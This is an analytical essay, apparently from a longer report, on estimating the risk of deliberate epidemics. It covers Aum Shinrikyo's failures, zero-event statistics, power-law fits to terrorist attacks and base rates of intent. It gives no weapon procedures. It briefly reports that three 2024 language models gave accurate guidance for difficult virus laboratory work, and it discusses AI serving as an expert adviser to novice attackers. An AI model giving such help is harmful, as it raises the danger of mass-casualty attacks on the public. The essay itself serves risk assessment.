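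Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who admires the book, raised the most awkward objection in Eden and colleagues' roundtable. He argued that the superpowers spent decades trying to make weapons that an army could store, aim and rely on, whereas terrorists who only want to kill civilians could settle for much less. The time states took may therefore exaggerate how hard the task is for terrorists. He pointed to the accidental anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. By the book's account, the Soviets had not yet finished developing the weapon. Ouagrham-Gormley replied that an accident isn't the use of a weapon, and that an agent becomes a weapon only once it has been developed, produced and tested with a means of delivery. That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Hymans, because an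 unfinished weapon can still kill a great many people.

Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, thought the Soviet programme was so badly run that its disappointments are little evidence of what a better-run programme could achieve with genetic engineering. Lynn Eden asked whether the argument would still hold with newer gene-editing tools, which became available as the book was nearing completion. Both questioned how far a barrier observed in the twentieth century can be projected forward, though neither claimed that tacit knowledge was unimportant.

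Language models have strengthened that doubt. Harvard's Belfer Center lists as a near-term risk that models can substitute for some knowledge that people used to acquire over decades of experience. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and report that three 2024 models gave accurate guidance for a demanding piece of laboratory work with a virus.

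The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can acquire difficult practical skills without an expert beside him. But he succeeded at chemistry, which is the side of Danzig's contrast where written instructions are supposed to work. The test of the models is more relevant, but it concerns accurate instructions, and the Soviet production team already had 400 pages of instructions. Unlike a document, a model can answer questions when something goes wrong. The Soviet developers could also answer questions, and in person, yet the work took three more years. But the Soviets were trying to meet a military standard, so Hymans's objection applies here as well.

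In the Hear This Idea interview, Ouagrham-Gormley didn't rule out that AI could one day contribute to a biological weapon. But she insisted that a tool is only as dangerous as the person using it, and she doubted that a machine could take over the judgements an experienced scientist makes by eye. She was sceptical partly because chatbots invented quotations and sources, which is a weaker reason now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and that AI agents can operate some laboratory equipment. It also says that the effect on real-world risk remains very uncertain, partly because of material barriers to production.

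Her point about the user has held up better. According to Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, somebody in an improvised laboratory often wouldn't recognize the gaps in their knowledge, and might not understand for weeks why their cultures had failed. A model can diagnose only the mistakes that its user notices and describes. Aum's failures are strong evidence of how hard the work was for people with books and no suitable mentor, but weaker evidence of how hard it would be for people with an expert adviser available at every step.

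### How far one cult can be generalised

The *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of the older literature, observed that people who dismiss the danger of CBRN terrorism and people who fear it both cite Aum. Sceptics reason that if a rich and determined organisation with its own scientists could not manage a biological attack, smaller groups have little hope. Bergen (2026), a national security analyst, suggests that Bush administration officials might have worried less about al-Qaeda and weapons of mass destruction if they had known this history better. Hymans called the idea of a lone terrorist making such a weapon in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy".

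A smaller group would have less money and fewer people than Aum, but it would not necessarily do worse in every way, as this reasoning assumes. Several of the cult's failures came from its hierarchy and its leader's fantasies, and a competent individual could avoid them. For example, the 2001 anthrax letters, for which the FBI's suspect was a single trained insider, killed five people, while Aum's biological programme killed nobody despite having hundreds of millions of dollars behind it. Skill evidently mattered more than the attacker's own budget, though the sender also had access to an expensive laboratory that someone else had paid for.

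Others see Aum's failures as a near miss. In *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (Security Debrief, 2011), Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation argued that luck and the cult's strange internal dynamics had prevented much worse, and that "being hard and being impossible are a long way apart". Danzig was struck by how the cult kept returning to biology after each failure. He compared the threat from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but "one of those chambers turns out to be loaded". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a similar group with AI assistance could do far more damage.

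The cult's record with sarin supports the view that its failures were near misses. It botched an attack in March 1994, killed seven people in June and struck the Tokyo subway nine months later. Its biological work shows much less sign of learning. After three years and a change of agent, the cult was still releasing harmless material, and Bleek thinks further obstacles would have stopped it even if it had overcome the ones it met. Persistence helped where members could see what had gone wrong and correct it. An AI adviser that helped such a group find its mistakes in biology too would make the near-miss view more plausible than it was in 1995.

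A more cautious view is that Aum was too unusual to support any general rate. Bleek warns against generalising from a single case, particularly this one. Ouagrham-Gormley herself told the roundtable that Aum's resources and stable surroundings made it more like a state than most terrorist groups are. Few organisations could have run two weapons programmes for five years with so little police interference.

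The case can still inform one term of the risk formula, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The glossary with Bleek's report lists six biological attacks by the cult and 12 chemical ones. None of the biological attacks hurt anyone, while two of the chemical attacks, Matsumoto and Tokyo, caused mass casualties. The biological attacks were far from independent, since the same people repeated the same mistakes, so it is more realistic to count one trial for the toxin and one for anthrax. If each trial had a 1 in 3 chance of success, the probability of two failures would be 44 per cent. With six independent trials, the probability that all would fail would be only about 9 per cent, and six failures would be fairly good evidence that the true chance was lower. Aum's biological record is consistent with a low chance of success, but it is too limited to show how low.

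Aum's record is almost no help in estimating how often people attempt mass-casualty attacks. Aum is famous because it attacked, and nobody has counted the wealthy apocalyptic groups that never did. Its 18 attacks also should not be counted as 18 separate decisions to attempt mass murder, because they came from one small circle and some were aimed at particular individuals. Even the cult's motives for choosing biology are an uncertain guide to anyone else's. After his programme had failed, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his organisation had become interested in these weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Nobody knows how many other groups heard the same warnings and did nothing.

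## Turning a few events into an annual probability

Calculating an annual probability from past events requires a count of those events over time, and for deliberate epidemics the count is zero. Righetti puts the annual chance that a lone actor will cause one without help from AI at 0.15 per cent. Standard statistical methods can estimate a rate from a record with no events, but they give figures several times higher than his, and the record is compatible with rates much higher than those.

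### What zero events can show

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, in which events happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ events a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

probability of no events = e^(−λT)

where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, for example, the chance of 55 years without an event is 58 per cent.

The simplest way to estimate λ is to divide the number of events by the number of years, as *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) does for catastrophes that have already happened. If there have been no events, the estimate and its calculated margin of error are both zero, which, taken literally, would make it certain that nobody will ever cause an epidemic on purpose.

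A record with no events can still put an upper limit on the annual rate. No terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic in the 55 years from 1970, when the Global Terrorism Database begins, to 2024. If the true rate were 5.5 per cent a year, the chance of seeing no such attack in that time would be only about 5 per cent, so 5.5 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound. A shortcut called the rule of three approximates this bound by dividing three by the number of years. The limit is weak, because it doesn't exclude a rate of 5 per cent, which would mean an average of one epidemic attack every 20 years.

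To get a single best estimate, an analyst has to choose a prior. Laplace's rule treats every annual probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely at the outset. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009), written by a group of scientific advisers for the US Department of Defense, notes in a footnote that after drawing N white balls in a row from an urn, the chance that the next is white is (N + 1)/(N + 2). After 55 years without an epidemic attack, the rule therefore gives a 56/57 chance of another such year and a 1.8 per cent chance of an attack. The prior is hard to defend here, since anyone who held it in 1970 would have expected an epidemic attack every second year.

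The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. After 55 years without an attack, its mean estimate is 0.5/56, or 0.9 per cent, about half of Laplace's estimate from the same record. Laplace's rule in effect adds two years to the record, one of them with an attack, while the Jeffreys prior adds one year with half an attack. Because the record contains no attacks, the numerator in both estimates comes entirely from these additions.

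Small decisions about which events and years to count matter as much as the choice of prior. Counting the 1977 influenza as an accidental release would give one event instead of none and triple the Jeffreys estimate to 2.7 per cent. If an analyst used only the years since 2000, believing that earlier years did not resemble the present, the record would be 25 years with no events, which gives an upper bound of 12 per cent and a Jeffreys estimate of 1.9 per cent.

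The record is also poor at separating one low rate from another:

| True annual rate | Chance of 55 years without an event |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 99% |
| 0.15% | 92% |
| 0.3% | 85% |
| 1.5% | 44% |
| 5.5% | 5% |

Suppose one analyst believes the rate is 0.3 per cent and another believes it is 1.5 per cent. The probability of the quiet years is 0.85 under the first rate and 0.44 under the second. The record is therefore about twice as probable under the lower rate, a likelihood ratio of about 2. Someone who had thought the two analysts equally likely to be right should now favour the first by about two to one. Half a century of observation thus provides only modest evidence for choosing between two rates that differ by a factor of five.

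Righetti thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the true annual probability lies between 0.02 and 1.4 per cent. The top of that range is 70 times the bottom, but the years without an attack favour the bottom over the top by only about two to one. An analyst who used the Jeffreys prior and only the count of attacks would need more than 330 years without one to reach Righetti's mean of 0.15 per cent. Righetti instead got that figure by multiplying estimates of how many people have the skill, how many would try, how many would be stopped and how often a release would start an epidemic. Those estimates may be good, but the lack of attacks can't settle whether they are right or whether the true figure is ten times higher.

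The count is better evidence about an earlier step in his model, the chance of an attack, whether or not it starts an epidemic. He puts that chance at about 1 per cent a year, with a range from 0.1 to 8 per cent. At 8 per cent a year, the chance of 55 years without an attack would be only about 1 per cent. The top of the range therefore looks too high, provided that people had the means throughout the period and that somebody would have noticed a failed attack, but both conditions are doubtful.

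### The size of terrorist attacks

Analysts who find no large events can try to learn from small ones. Earthquakes, for example, become about ten times rarer with each point on the Richter scale, so a long record of minor tremors helps seismologists estimate how often major ones occur. If the sizes of terrorist attacks follow a similar pattern, data on thousands of ordinary attacks can help analysts estimate how often extreme ones occur.

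In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) studied a database of more than 28,000 attacks since 1968, of which 10,878 had killed or injured somebody. The average deadly attack killed about four people, while the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749. They found that, among attacks with at least 12 deaths, the frequency of attacks that kill x people was roughly proportional to x^(−2.38). This is a power law with an exponent of 2.38. A smaller exponent means that large attacks are less rare.

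A power law has a heavy tail, so very large events, though rare, account for much of the total harm. Clauset and colleagues illustrate this with human height. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with about the same average as now, nearly 60,000 of them would be as tall as the tallest man on record, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. The average of such a population is unreliable because a single new member can change it a great deal.

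Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated how likely an attack as deadly as 11 September was. Their data covered 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, 994 of which killed at least ten people. With an exponent of 2.4, the share of those larger attacks that would kill at least 2,749 is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. The expected number of such attacks among the 994 is therefore 0.38, which gives a 32 per cent chance of at least one under the Poisson formula.

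That calculation treats the exponent as known exactly. To allow for error, they removed the New York attack from the data, drew thousands of random samples from the attacks that remained, fitted a curve to each sample and averaged the results. They also tried two other heavy-tailed curves, because the data could not show which of the three was right. (Clauset and colleagues had thought in 2007 that they could rule out one of these, the log-normal.)

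| Curve fitted to the larger attacks | Chance of at least one attack as large as 11 September, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, tail starting where the data suggest | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, tail starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The central estimates of 11 to 35 per cent correspond to about 0.3 to 1.1 per cent a year. The exact figure is unreliable, but 11 September is not an outlier under any of the curves, and that conclusion seems sound. When Clauset and Woodard repeated the power-law analysis with the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, the estimate for the whole period rose to 53 per cent, with an interval from 12 to 85 per cent.

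Forecasts depend even more on the expected number of attacks of all sizes. For 2012 to 2021, the power law gave a 12 per cent chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 46 per cent if there were 2,000 and 94 per cent if there were 10,000. JASON had earlier put the chance for the next decade at only 7 per cent, largely because it used the average since 1968, about 240 deadly attacks a year, when the recent number was far higher. No attack between 2012 and 2021 matched 11 September, but the three curves had given that outcome a 54 to 81 per cent chance with 2,000 attacks a year, so it is a weak test of them.

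### From bombs to epidemics

Extending the curve to 10,000 deaths, the threshold Righetti uses, gives a probability of about 0.16 per cent a year, based on an exponent of 2.4 and 994 larger attacks in 40 years. This is close to his baseline of 0.15 per cent only by coincidence, because his figure is for lone actors who start epidemics, while the extrapolation covers every kind of attacker and is based mostly on attacks with bombs and guns. With the number of attacks seen in 2007, the same curve would give about 1 per cent.

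The more basic difficulty is that an epidemic's toll depends on how the disease spreads and how well governments respond, and the record of bombings measures neither. JASON raises a similar worry about earthquakes, noting that even a perfect record of tremors would not help predict the shock from an asteroid strike, which has a separate cause. Its example from terrorism is a nuclear weapon, whose use could be much more likely than the curve for past attacks suggests.

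Restricting the data to chemical and biological attacks doesn't help much, because there are so few. Clauset and colleagues had 19, and fitted an exponent of 1.5 to deaths and injuries combined. One attack, the sarin release in Tokyo, accounts for about 96 per cent of the casualties, and they warn that the database overstates the toll of that attack. A power law with an exponent below 2 has an infinite average, so the fit, taken literally, implies unlimited expected harm from the next attack. Clauset and Woodard estimated a 2.3 per cent chance that a chemical or biological attack would match 11 September over the 40 years, with an interval from 0 to 8.5 per cent. Such attacks had a heavier tail than bombings but were so rare that bombs still dominated the risk.

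Natural epidemics are the nearest guide to the harm, and their death tolls also have a heavy tail. Righetti compares several estimates based on past epidemics and forecasts. Most imply an average of 1–4.5 million deaths once an epidemic has passed his threshold. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to 0.4–1.1 million. Much of the expected harm therefore comes from epidemics that a lone actor may be unable to cause. The forecasters he cites thought human-caused epidemics of that size were far less likely than the natural record implies.

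### Testing the assumptions

These calculations assume that attacks are independent, occur at a constant rate and come from one population. Introducing Clauset and Woodard's paper in *Editorial*, Paddock (2013) reports that other statisticians questioned whether terrorist events were independent and alike, and their doubts were reasonable.

Terrorism comes in waves, such as the anarchist bombings of the late nineteenth century and the hijackings around 1970. A successful attack also encourages imitators. Mohler's *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) cites "self-exciting" models of terrorism and of civilian deaths in Iraq, in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. Clauset and colleagues also found that severe attacks were correlated over time, with signs of a roughly 13-year cycle that they could not explain.

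A quiet period is weaker evidence of low risk if attacks cluster. Suppose epidemic attacks came in bursts of three, because the first success showed others that it could be done. A long-run average of 1.5 per cent a year would then mean one burst every 200 years, and the chance of 55 quiet years would be 76 per cent instead of 44 per cent. The upper bound of 5.5 per cent a year would apply to bursts, so the bound for attacks would be three times as high, or about 16 per cent. The first attack would also be a reason to expect more very soon, which a constant rate cannot represent.

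The overall rate of terrorism has varied greatly. In Clauset and Woodard's data, deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Clauset and colleagues offer some evidence that the rate of severe attacks was stable, with an average gap of 6.9 days between them from 1977 to 1997 and 5.3 days from 1998 to 2006. However, their threshold for a severe attack varied between periods and was higher in the later years. Clauset and Woodard used a fixed threshold of ten deaths and found that the share of attacks passing it stayed at about 8 per cent, so the number of severe attacks must have increased along with the total.

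The assumption of a constant rate is even weaker for biological attacks, because the tools available in 1970 were much poorer than those of 2024. An analyst studying the effect of AI is in any case asking about a rate that has changed. The historical average can serve as a baseline for that comparison only if it reflects recent conditions.

The assumption that attacks come from a single population is also doubtful. Clauset (2009) notes in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* that the power law still holds when researchers separate attacks by weapon or by the wealth of the country, but not when they separate them by region or tactic. Results for a smaller group can also depend heavily on technical choices. For attacks in rich countries, Clauset and Woodard put the chance of an event like 11 September at 3 per cent when they estimated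 the start of the tail from the data, and at 22 per cent when they set it at ten deaths. Novices who could attack only with AI's help would form a new population, with no past attacks to fit a curve to.

JASON concluded from such problems that nobody can check a model of an event that has never happened, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". It saw one way forward, which was for modelers to test their predictions on small events that are common enough to provide a test, specify how the frequency of small events relates to that of large ones, and justify treating both as products of the same process. Even then, the tests on small events would not reveal whether large ones had different causes.

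For bioterrorism, JASON suggested collecting evidence on hoaxes, threats, efforts to obtain restricted materials and failed attempts, to see whether their frequency rises and falls with that of small successful attacks. This would be useful, though databases miss many such cases. JASON's position is right as a standard for prediction, but a government or company that must decide on safeguards now can't wait for a validated model. It can still use an unvalidated estimate to compare options, as long as it doesn't treat agreement among models as validation.

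### Estimating events without precedent

Insurers face the same problem when they cover disasters that have never occurred. Carpenter and colleagues propose adapting insurers' methods to AI. They want to avoid what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event in memory is the worst that can happen.

Their model comes from American terrorism insurance. Each year the US Treasury's programme asks insurers for data, and one request described a car bomb spreading radioactive material in Atlanta, although nothing like it had happened anywhere. The request specified the date, street corner, wind and affected districts, and asked insurers to estimate what they would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

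Under the proposal, which Carpenter and colleagues call dark speculation, an agency would write a detailed story of an AI catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who price insurance, would estimate how often to expect such an event and how much it would cost. The agency would multiply the two figures, add the result to the expected losses from events that have already happened, and publish the total. It would then repeat the process with a new story, so that each round adds an estimate for a possible event that nobody had imagined before.

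The method has advantages over a simple count of past events. Writing a detailed story requires people to state what an attacker would have to do, and the story can show where someone could intervene. Separating the writers from the underwriters helps keep a dramatic story from seeming more probable than it is, since the underwriters are free to judge a frightening story almost impossible. The method can also cover a new population of attackers, for which there is no historical data.

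The insurance precedent, however, supports using expert judgment to estimate the losses from an imagined attack, but not its probability. In the Atlanta exercise, underwriters estimated only losses, and insurers know a good deal about what buildings and injuries cost. They have no comparable experience of how often terrorists succeed with a new technology. Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who ignores imagined events will underestimate the risk, but they measure the shortfall against the underwriters' own total and assume that errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero. Their proof therefore shows that leaving out scenarios lowers the estimate, but doesn't show that the higher estimate is correct.

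Small errors can also add up. Suppose underwriters are reluctant to give any story a probability below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the agency writes 200 stories about epidemics. The total would be 2 per cent a year, more than 13 times Righetti's baseline, even if most of the stories were close to impossible. Overlapping stories would raise the total further, because the same attack would count more than once.

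The results also depend on what the writers can imagine. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to invent variations on events they already know, that they may favour the dramatic, and that nobody will think of some dangers. Diverse teams would miss fewer dangers, but there is no way to tell how many they would still miss. Publishing the stories could also give attackers ideas.

The historical count can at least help identify estimates that are far too high. Suppose underwriters estimated the annual probabilities of a set of epidemic scenarios as if AI did not exist, and the total came to 10 per cent. At that rate, the chance of 55 years without any such epidemic would be about 0.4 per cent, so the estimates would almost certainly be too high. If the total came to 1 per cent, the chance would be 58 per cent, and the count would give no reason to correct the estimates.

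## Estimating how many people would attempt mass killing

Analysts can't tell from a record without epidemic attacks whether people lacked the wish or the ability to carry one out, so they need a separate estimate of intent. In *Who would destroy the world?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) imagined two worlds to show why intent matters. In one, almost everybody has access to weapons that could destroy humanity, but everybody is peaceful. In the other, a quarter of the population has access to a single such weapon, but the people are psychopaths. The second world is more dangerous, even though it has fewer weapons and fewer people can get to them.

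Righetti's model represents intent with the radicalization rate, the share of capable people who would seriously attempt such an attack in a given year. It counts only people who would start work on an attack unprompted and put in at least a month of serious, sustained effort, because the work would take at least that long. More people would press a button to start a pandemic, and more still would tell a survey that one would be good for the planet, but the rate excludes anyone who would go no further than that.

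### Rates from other kinds of violence

Nobody has counted the people who spend a month trying to cause an epidemic, so Righetti starts from counts of related acts. For each act, he multiplies the number of people who could have committed it by the number of years covered, then divides the number of cases by the result. For example, there have been 32 known plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War. With an average of 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years, that is about one plot a year per 400 million adults.

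| Reference class | Cases | Population and period | Rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots against US presidents | 32 | 175 million US adults, since the Second World War | 1 in 400 million |
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 6 | 333,000 pilots, 1970–2024 | 1 in 3 million |
| Public mass shootings | 158 | 250 million US adults, 1976–2018 | 1 in 66 million |
| Serial killers | 768 at the 1980s peak; 117 in the early 2010s | 250 million US adults | 1 in 3 million; 1 in 20 million |
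| Science graduates seeking biological agents other than toxins | About 6.5 | 21 million graduates, 1993–2024 | 1 in 100 million |

The figure for plots to kill presidents is probably too low, since some plots never became public. Righetti expects epidemic terrorism to be rarer than such plots. But wanting to kill one particular politician is also unusual, so he treats the rate of these plots as reasonably close to his best guess for epidemic terrorism.

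Pilots can decide to crash their own aircraft in a moment, and Righetti assumes that epidemic attacks are at least ten times rarer than such crashes. His rate for pilots is somewhat too low because he applies a recent number of pilots to the whole period, and there used to be fewer. Still, pilots deserve more attention than he gives them. An airline pilot can kill a hundred strangers on any working day, so difficulty can't explain why so few do. The rarity of these crashes is therefore evidence about how many people want to commit mass killing, though airlines screen their pilots and the main motive may be suicide.

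Mass shootings also take less work than building a biological weapon, and the American rate is four to six times that of the rest of the world, so this figure is too high for a global estimate. Research on offenders gives the comparison some support. *The role of grievance in fatal family violence* describes an early study that compared lone terrorists with people who carried out mass killings at schools and workplaces. The study found that most differences between the groups were superficial and that personal crises were common in all of them. However, a crisis may drive somebody to a shooting within days and be over long before they could finish a year of laboratory work.

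The count of serial killers is too low because it omits those the police never identified. But it includes anyone who murdered on two separate occasions, and few such people want to kill thousands, so Righetti again treats the rate as an upper bound. The fall from 768 to 117 is a reason not to treat any rate of violence as fixed by human nature.

People who have sought biological weapons are the closest match. START's database of CBRN events has 48 cases of individuals pursuing biological agents, 13 of them involving something other than a toxin. Righetti assumes that half of the 13 had degrees, which gives the 6.5 in the table. The rate may be too high, because many of these people would not have wanted an epidemic, or too low, because the database contains only three plots at the earliest stage. He thinks the two errors roughly cancel. The evidence is very thin, though, because education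 is unknown in about half the cases, so the 6.5 may be an extrapolation from three or four people.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher who helped with the report, instead went through the organisations that had sought CBRN weapons since 1970 and judged which would have tried to cause an epidemic if they could. She found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones. Counting these seven as about 2.5 cases gives a rate of 1 in 450 million.

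### Who might want everyone dead

Another method starts from people's beliefs. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, proposed a test in which everyone on Earth has a doomsday button. Anyone who would press it must want everyone else dead and be indifferent to their own survival. Most terrorists have aims that require humanity to survive. Torres points out that the Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have won Northern Ireland by wiping out the human race.

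Torres describes several kinds of people who might attempt mass killing. Apocalyptic believers may think the world has to be destroyed to be saved, and some radical environmentalists want humanity gone for the sake of other species. Negative utilitarians hold that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering, and a few could conclude from this that it would be best if nobody existed. Other people, such as some school shooters, have private grievances and want to kill as many others as possible when they die. Torres suspects that this last type is the most common. Righetti relies on a 2018 paper by Torres that collects 15 cases of people who expressed such wishes.

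The button test is too strict for Righetti's purposes, since 10,000 deaths are enough to count in his model. Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician who mailed bombs to bring down industrial society, did not want humanity to die out, but he might have accepted an epidemic. Any list of people who said they wanted humanity to die out is also incomplete. Simon Knutsson objected that Torres's list leaves out people who think it would be right to kill everyone but don't say so, and a careful plotter has good reason to hide such views.

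Righetti turns these types into a number in four steps:

1. He compares the size of online communities devoted to such ideas with those of mainstream movements, and estimates that about 450,000 Americans, 0.2 per cent of adults, hold beliefs whose extreme form could justify an epidemic.
2. Surveys on other causes suggest that 2 to 8 per cent of believers support extreme action. He allows up to four times as many here, because the beliefs are more extreme to begin with.
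3. From figures on American jihadists, the American far right and British environmental protesters, he assumes that between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 600,000 of these extremists act violently each year.
4. He guesses that 10 to 50 per cent of those who act would try to cause an epidemic.

The median result is 0.1 attempts a year among 210 million American adults, or one per 2.1 billion adults. The mean is 0.46 attempts a year, or about one per 460 million adults, because some combinations of high assumptions raise the average. The mean is the right figure for calculating expected harm.

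Righetti considers this method more likely to underestimate than overestimate, because it excludes people without an ideology and those who adopt one to justify what they already wanted to do. But the estimate in his fourth step looks high. Guy Bartkus held almost exactly the beliefs that worry Torres, yet he attacked a single building, bombing a Californian fertility clinic in 2025. According to Public Seminar's *Lonely Anti-Natalists and Radical Vegans* (2025), he described himself and a close friend as negative utilitarians and antinatalists, people who think it wrong to have children.

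In his appendix, Righetti averages the two methods and estimates that 1 in 1 billion people would attempt mass killing each year, with a range from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 5 billion. His model uses much higher rates: about 1 in 3 million for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 1 in 33 million for science graduates and 1 in 100 million for everyone else. The rate for science graduates is about 30 times the appendix's estimate.

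An arithmetic error may explain part of the gap. The main text gives the presidential rate as 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million, but 400 million person-years passed for each plot. The correct rate is 0.0025 per million, about 40 times lower. On a logarithmic scale, Righetti's 0.03 per million for science graduates is midway between the mistaken 0.1 and the 0.01 for people who sought biological weapons. With the correct rate, the midpoint would be 0.005, a sixth of the figure he uses.

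The rates in Righetti's model also look high compared with the historical record. If they applied to everyone in his three groups, about 220 million people worldwide, two or three people a year would spend a month or more trying to cause an epidemic. START's database lists 13 individuals in about 30 years who sought any biological agent other than a toxin. The model's rates could still be right if most attempts stay secret, which some experts told Righetti is true of ricin.

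### How long people keep going

A month of effort counts as an attempt but is rarely enough to succeed. Righetti assumes that 32 per cent of those who put in one month continue to three months, 16 per cent to six, 8 per cent to twelve and 4 per cent to twenty-four. The share still trying is therefore roughly one divided by the number of months.

The evidence for this curve is indirect. Hadshar's reading of bomb plots and biological cases suggests that people persist longer, with 46 to 58 per cent lasting three months and 5 to 45 per cent lasting a year, but these figures are probably too high because people who gave up early seldom appear in case studies. Biosecurity specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions) expected about 35 per cent to last three months and 5 per cent to last a year. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at how long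 people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. His range for a full year is 2 to 30 per cent.

Persistence matters because a novice's chance of success depends heavily on how long they keep working. The median forecaster gave a science graduate a 0.8 per cent chance of completing the laboratory work in three months, 3.5 per cent in six and 7 per cent in a year. Suppose 1,000 such people start, and about 680 give up before three months, 160 more before six, and another 80 before a year. On these figures, about ten would succeed, including five or six of the 80 who lasted at least a year.

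An AI model that helped only people willing to work for a year would therefore help few would-be attackers. If a model let novices do in three months what now takes a year, all 320 who lasted three months would have a 7 per cent chance of success, and about 22 would succeed instead of ten, even if no more people wanted to try. Righetti concludes that AI would have to speed novices up a great deal to make a large difference. He assumes that AI would not change how long people persist, but acknowledges that it could affect motivation. Many people abandon hard projects because they get stuck, and an AI that gave good advice might keep some of them going.

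### Whether the able and the willing overlap

Holden Karnofsky argues in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) that few people have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer also want to use that expertise to do so. But an expert could probably guide a novice remotely by exchanging pictures, video and advice. If an AI model could do the same, any determined person would have an expert adviser and would no longer need to be an expert.

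Karnofsky's example of a dangerous model would give a novice with perhaps $50,000 and six months a better than 10 per cent chance of success. On Righetti's curve, only about one in six people who put in a month would still be working after six months.

How much the number of attempts would rise if more people became capable of mass killing depends on why so few people are both capable and willing. The reason may simply be that both groups are small, with skilled people no less willing than anyone else. Karnofsky cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble viruses of one kind from published data. If each had a 1 in 100 million chance per year of wanting to attempt an attack, there would be about one attempt every 3,300 years. If skill and willingness are unrelated in this way, making a hundred times as many people capable would produce a hundred times as many capable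 attackers.

Amodei, by contrast, thinks that the people who acquire such skills are unusually unlikely to want mass death. If so, the newcomers would be more likely than the experts to attempt mass killing, and attempts would rise more than a hundredfold. Righetti instead assumes that biology PhDs make attempts at ten times the rate of science graduates, because the PhDs are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. On that assumption, if all the newcomers were science graduates, attempts would rise only about elevenfold.

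There is some evidence for Amodei's view. *The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with a sample of the general population. The terrorists were more likely to have criminal convictions, a history of substance abuse, low self-control and no job, and less likely to have been to university. These traits would make a long technical project harder. But most lone-actor terrorists used guns or bombs, so the comparison is weak evidence about the few who would prefer to spread a disease.

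The anthrax letters are the clearest exception to Karnofsky's claim. If the FBI was right to suspect Bruce Ivins, he was both able and willing to kill. One case among roughly 150,000 biology PhDs over 25 years is a rate of about 1 in 4 million per year, close to the rate Righetti uses for this group. However, Ivins's suspected motive was to win support for his anthrax vaccine research. Someone with that motive would have no reason to want civilisation to end, so the case is weak evidence that experts want epidemics.

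Educated people have also sought biological weapons for other reasons. About half of the individuals who pursued agents other than toxins seem to have had science degrees, although science graduates make up less than a tenth of the people in Righetti's model. That would make science graduates about ten times as likely as other people to try. The sample is tiny, but it is evidence against the idea that scientific training and the wish to use such weapons almost never occur in the same person.

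Terrorist organisations can combine the two by recruiting scientists, as Aum Shinrikyo and Iraqi insurgents did. Karnofsky's argument therefore applies best to loners, who can't recruit scientists but could use AI instead. For an organisation that already has scientists, AI would mainly make up for the scientists' weaknesses.

### Whether intent is fixed

Many terrorists want attention for a cause, which is easier to get with a bomb or an assassination than with a disease. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists to chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person and so are less likely to kill the groups' own supporters. Even the plan for September 11 was doubted by some in al-Qaeda because of its scale and complexity. COVID-19 showed what an epidemic can do, but research that Righetti cites found no sign that it made biological weapons more attractive to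 either group. If these groups are typical, making biological weapons easier to produce would lead to few additional attempts.

COVID-19 is evidence only about the effect of publicity, though, because it did not make an attack any easier. It is also better evidence about organisations than about loners, who have fewer allies to protect and may be more likely to copy others. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and half were by people who were inspired by a movement but had no connection to any group. Some research suggests that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to imitation. A widely reported biological attack, even a failed one, could do the same.

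Some killers also want far more deaths than they achieve. Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, hoped to match the spectacle of the Oklahoma City bombing. Their propane bombs failed to explode, but Torres notes that they could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Torres thinks the pair would have pressed a doomsday button, though nobody can know that. The number of victims can therefore be a poor measure of how many people an attacker wanted to kill.

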